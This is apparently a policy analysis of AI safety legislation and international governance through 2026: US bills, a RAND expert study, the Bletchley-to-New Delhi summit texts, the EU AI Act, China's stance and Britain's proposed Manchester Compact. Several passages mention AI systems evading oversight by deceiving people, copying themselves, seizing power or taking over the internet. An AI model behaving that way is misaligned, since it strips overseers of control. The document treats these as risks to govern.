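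The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican support because the revised bill dropped preemption of state laws. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the July version, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. A single national rule is one of the main attractions of a federal law for companies, so they and their allies have less reason to support a bill that adds federal duties without removing state ones.

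In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and that the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is now. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

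### Can legislators agree without agreeing on extinction?

The bills' sponsors offer some evidence that lawmakers can agree on more than disclosure without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Moran and Lieu wrote the kill-switch bill together, although Lieu has said that AI could destroy the world and Moran said when he introduced the bill that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". The July FRONTIER Act, which had six sponsors, also went beyond disclosure and would have let the government suspend a model's development. Its threshold was 50 casualties, so lawmakers could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

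There are signs of agreement outside Congress too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument depends on how quickly AI changes, so people who doubt that AI will ever threaten humanity can accept it too.

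Disclosure can also provide evidence about the risks policymakers disagree on. Representative George Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own (Rep. Whitesides). A legislator who thinks the fear of self-improving AI is exaggerated could vote for the bill in the hope that the results would show this.

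But sponsoring a bill is easier than passing one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required transparency, incident reporting and outside audits, which is close to the package legislators supposedly agree on. The three state laws are better evidence that such a package can pass, but they are weak evidence of what Republicans in Congress would accept, because Democrats control all three legislatures.

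The idea therefore holds for writing a bipartisan disclosure or testing bill, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for passing one in Congress. Legislators who disagree about extinction will also find it hard to agree on how strict a law should be, because a published framework may seem sufficient to someone worried about a cyberattack with 50 casualties and nearly useless to someone worried about human extinction. The coalition that wrote to the Senate called the risks "plausibly existential" and considered voluntary transparency too weak without binding standards and mandatory audits.

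### What RAND's experts thought would work

A study by the RAND Corporation suggests that disclosure also appeals to specialists. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy to judge how desirable and how feasible 11 kinds of measures were as ways to make a catastrophe less likely. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and members can revise their views after learning what the others think.

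After three rounds, the experts were not very optimistic about any of the 11 measures, and they had become more doubtful that most were feasible. They gave their highest ratings to incentives to find and disclose risks and to voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, so Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that do not need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

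These ratings are a weak guide to what would work now. RAND published the study in March 2026 but surveyed the experts in January and February 2025, before SB 53 passed and well before AI agents began breaking into other companies. Feasibility can change quickly. Since the survey, Illinois has made audits mandatory, and the White House has told developers to hire auditors. The study also had only 24 participants, so choosing different experts might have changed the ranking.

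A low rating for mandatory audits can also mean that an expert thinks they would fail to prevent a disaster, or that they would help but Congress would never pass them. Only the first view gives a legislator a reason to vote no. The second is a prediction about how legislators will vote, and it will be wrong if enough of them vote for audits anyway. The panel's forecast about Congress has held up better than its doubts about audits, because there is still no comprehensive federal law, though less than two of the five to ten years have passed.

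### January 2027

Democrats will control both the House and the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, including the July FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could combine them when they do. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act already have a similar structure, with a Commerce Department regulator that can block dangerous models.

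Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has been pending. In October she proposed six principles for regulating AI that cover both catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). A plan that broad could make it harder to win the Republican votes that most bills will still need in the Senate.

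## Why governments have not agreed with one another

Governments have found it much easier to agree that AI is risky than to agree on what to do about it. They have issued joint statements at four international AI summits since 2023. Only the first statement, from Bletchley Park in England, both warned of catastrophic harm and had the United States, Britain and China among its signers. All three also endorsed the latest statement, from New Delhi, but it does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm".

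### Four summit texts

Officials negotiate these statements closely, so the wording is a fair guide to what all the signers could accept. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or "unintended issues of control". The signers thus agreed on the first of the four questions, whether the risk is real, but they were much vaguer on the others. They called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and the possible responses. They resolved to act "as appropriate" and accepted that national approaches might differ, so a government could sign whether it planned a licensing law or no action at all.

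Advocates noticed the declaration's limits at once. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant graded the wording "maybe B+". The declaration did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, but the participant was impressed by who had signed it and hoped that stronger treaties would follow.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific text. In a ministerial statement published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), ministers described "severe risks" from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and from models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit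 in February 2025.

| Summit text | Strongest warning | Response to the risk | Signers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research, and national policies that may differ | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "Severe risks" | Proposals for risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
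| Paris, February 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Takes note of earlier voluntary commitments | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | "Industry-led voluntary measures" | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The growing number of signers does not prove that weaker wording attracts more governments, because Bletchley was a small, closed event, while more than 100 countries sent representatives to New Delhi. Following the same three governments from one text to the next is more informative. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, where the text was more specific. This fits the idea that governments are less likely to sign detailed texts, but the Seoul statement does not show why China was missing. Brazil also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

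### Vance's case against the safety frame

The United States had a new president by the time of the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance made the clearest official case against treating AI mainly as a danger (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and that the future would be won by reliable power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

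Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, and urged governments to check whether such rules would benefit the public or the company. He said that smaller firms faced endless legal costs under the EU's privacy law and that some businesses had blocked European users. He also said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian regimes.

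The privacy law is a reasonable example of a rule that burdens small firms more, though a law can exempt them, as California's SB 53 largely does. More importantly, Vance argued about the cost of regulation and hardly discussed whether people could control much more capable systems. Near the end he acknowledged that some safety concerns were still valid. But he also said that AI "will never replace human beings", a forecast that anyone who expects superintelligence would reject. Someone who shares Vance's forecast has far less reason to pay for precautions.

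### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, as Business Standard (2025) reported, but their complaints differed. A British government spokesperson said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. By that account, Britain wanted a statement with more substance, although it may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration.

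Fear of extinction can hardly explain the American refusal, because the statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) does not mention extinction. It does include commitments to international coordination, including a United Nations dialogue on AI governance. A year later in New Delhi, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named that dialogue as an example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear" and said that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The Trump administration therefore objected to international governance as well as to the warning.

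The United States, whose delegation Kratsios led, still endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (Brookings, 2026) notes that the declaration refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and suggests that Washington may be open to that kind of cooperation. The final text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. A draft of February 10, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (Council of the EU, 2026), is almost identical, so the wording was in place before the delegates arrived.

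Safety faded from the texts partly because of American objections, but Brookings also attributes the change to countries that want a share of AI's benefits and fear that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut them out. A government whose citizens cannot afford AI may care more about access than about the risk that a Californian laboratory will lose control of an AI system.

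Endorsing the declaration took little effort. China endorsed it even though, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, one participant found the Chinese presence in New Delhi "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

### Europe's "systemic risk"

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, can spread widely and can significantly affect the EU's market, for instance through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition has no casualty threshold and is broad enough to cover both mass discrimination and a loss of control, so members of the European Parliament could vote for the category without deciding which of the two worried them more.

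The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not need official approval before releasing it.

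The timetable for these models is as follows:

- August 2025: the duties began to apply to new models.
- August 2026: the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.
- August 2027: models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, but it did not propose changing these three dates. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

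The EU passed its AI law without waiting for the United States or China. Acting alone was less of a disadvantage for the EU than it would be for either of them, because few leading developers are European and foreign developers want access to its market. The law also regulates the danger without trying to slow AI development, the measure that rivalry between countries makes hardest to adopt.

### China's official position

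Beijing has considered the danger of losing control of AI, and Chinese documents describe it more vividly than any of the summit texts. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize power from humans. The government's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 calls on developers to always keep AI under human control.

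Neither document proposes slowing down. The framework relies on technical safeguards, monitoring and standards, and the initiative opposes using technological monopolies or coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. In August 2025 China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Spreading AI through an economy is different from training more powerful models, so the plan is only indirect evidence about China's approach to frontier development. But a government that is behind in advanced chips, and sees American export controls as an attempt to keep it behind, has an obvious reason to distrust a proposed slowdown.

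China's promotion of open-source AI is also hard to reconcile with its language on control, because a developer cannot recall a model or shut down every copy once people have downloaded it. At the time of the Paris summit, China argued that accessibility would ensure that the whole world benefited (Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025).

These documents show what Chinese officials are willing to write, which may differ from what they would do. They cannot settle the argument in Congress over whether China would exploit American restraint, because none was written in response to an offer of limits that both countries could verify.

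### The United Nations in September

On September 21, 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI. More than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. The declaration went further than any summit text on whether governments must act, calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before developers release a model. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed by the next day.

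Burnham, the British prime minister, instead told the assembly on September 22 that Britain could be an "honest broker" and draw up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Hours earlier at the same event, President Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham may have stayed out of the Nordic declaration to remain acceptable to Washington as a broker, but that is a guess.

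A day later, Barrett reported that technology company heads were urging the United Nations to act. Their appeal is evidence that some companies want a referee, as they had told Congress earlier that month. Appealing to the UN does not get around the disagreement between governments, because the UN has little power of its own over AI companies. The General Assembly can recommend rules but generally cannot impose them, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

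### Burnham's "Manchester Compact"

Burnham went further on November 30, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could become a technology that causes significant harm (Barker (2026), *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He was thinking of recursive self-improvement with little or no human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had just briefed him in a letter. The institute's view is that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times (2026), *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

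Hackers had attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. That is evidence of misuse, but it is little evidence of whether AI could soon escape human control, which was the subject of his main proposal.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host the summit that November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), his office lists four "guardrails":

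1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third items on the list resemble the disclosure and audit rules that American states have passed. The first could be far stricter, depending on how governments interpret it. If they took it literally, they would have to stop any system whose developer could not show that people would remain able to correct it. They could also treat it as a goal that every company already claims to share. The list includes no deadline or penalty, and nothing in it directly limits recursive self-improvement, the danger Burnham had just described.

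The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may settle some of the disagreement between governments. That timetable may be too slow if the danger is close. Amodei feared that AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet by September 2027, two months before G20 leaders meet in Manchester.

### International principles before a British law

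Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament has been pressing for stronger rules at home, partly through the lawmakers ControlAI recruited. The government is delaying only the rules for AI models. Burnham has announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the government is passing a cybersecurity bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

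There is a reasonable case for this order. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law would have limited influence over how they train their models. Companies would also rather follow one set of standards than several. But the EU had already shown that a government can regulate foreign developers that sell in its market. The decision may also have a domestic cause, since a government that cannot agree on rules can announce an international effort more easily than it can draft a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

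### Why each government waits for the others

Broad wording helps governments reach a joint statement because each can keep its own view of how urgent the danger is and what to do about it. But it also makes it hard to predict from a signature what a government will do next, and that uncertainty does more harm when governments are rivals.

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to slow frontier development. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 6. If both race, each gets 3. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Unlike the companies in the earlier example, each government would rather slow down if it knew the other would too. But slowing down is the better choice only if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. A joint statement that a government could sign without giving anything up should barely change that estimate, because a government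 that planned to race would sign it too.

Inspections could help by revealing cheating early. If that raised the payoff for slowing down alone from 0 to 2, a government would need to be only 50 percent confident that the other would slow down too. A statement with a verification plan could therefore matter more than one with a stronger warning.

This works only if both governments think a shared slowdown is better than winning. If racing alone is worth 8 instead of 5, racing is always better, however trustworthy the other side is. Trump's claim that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins implies payoffs of this kind. To change his mind, Burnham would have to persuade him that the winner might lose control of the superintelligence, so they would be back to negotiating over whether the risk is real.

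### Shared vocabulary as a first step

Defenders of the summits argue that governments cannot negotiate rules until they agree on what they are talking about. The UK government said in 2023 that Bletchley had established agreement on the risks and a process for working on them. The protection of the ozone layer is a good precedent. Governments signed a convention in 1985 that contained no binding cuts in harmful chemicals, then agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

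Some of the Bletchley declaration's language appears in law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats its phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and attributes it to international approaches. The Seoul ministers also built on the declaration when they described how a model might evade oversight.

After Seoul, however, the summit texts said less about catastrophic risk. The Paris statement contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, and the New Delhi declaration dropped even the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. Shared wording may make a later agreement easier to draft, but governments can stop using it when a new president or summit host has other priorities.

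The institutions have lasted better. Britain launched its AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley summit, and three years later its staff wrote the letter that Burnham asked them to make public. The American equivalent survived under a new name and, according to Brookings, still convenes an international network of such institutes. If governments agree on inspections, the staff of these institutes are the people most likely to know how to carry them out.
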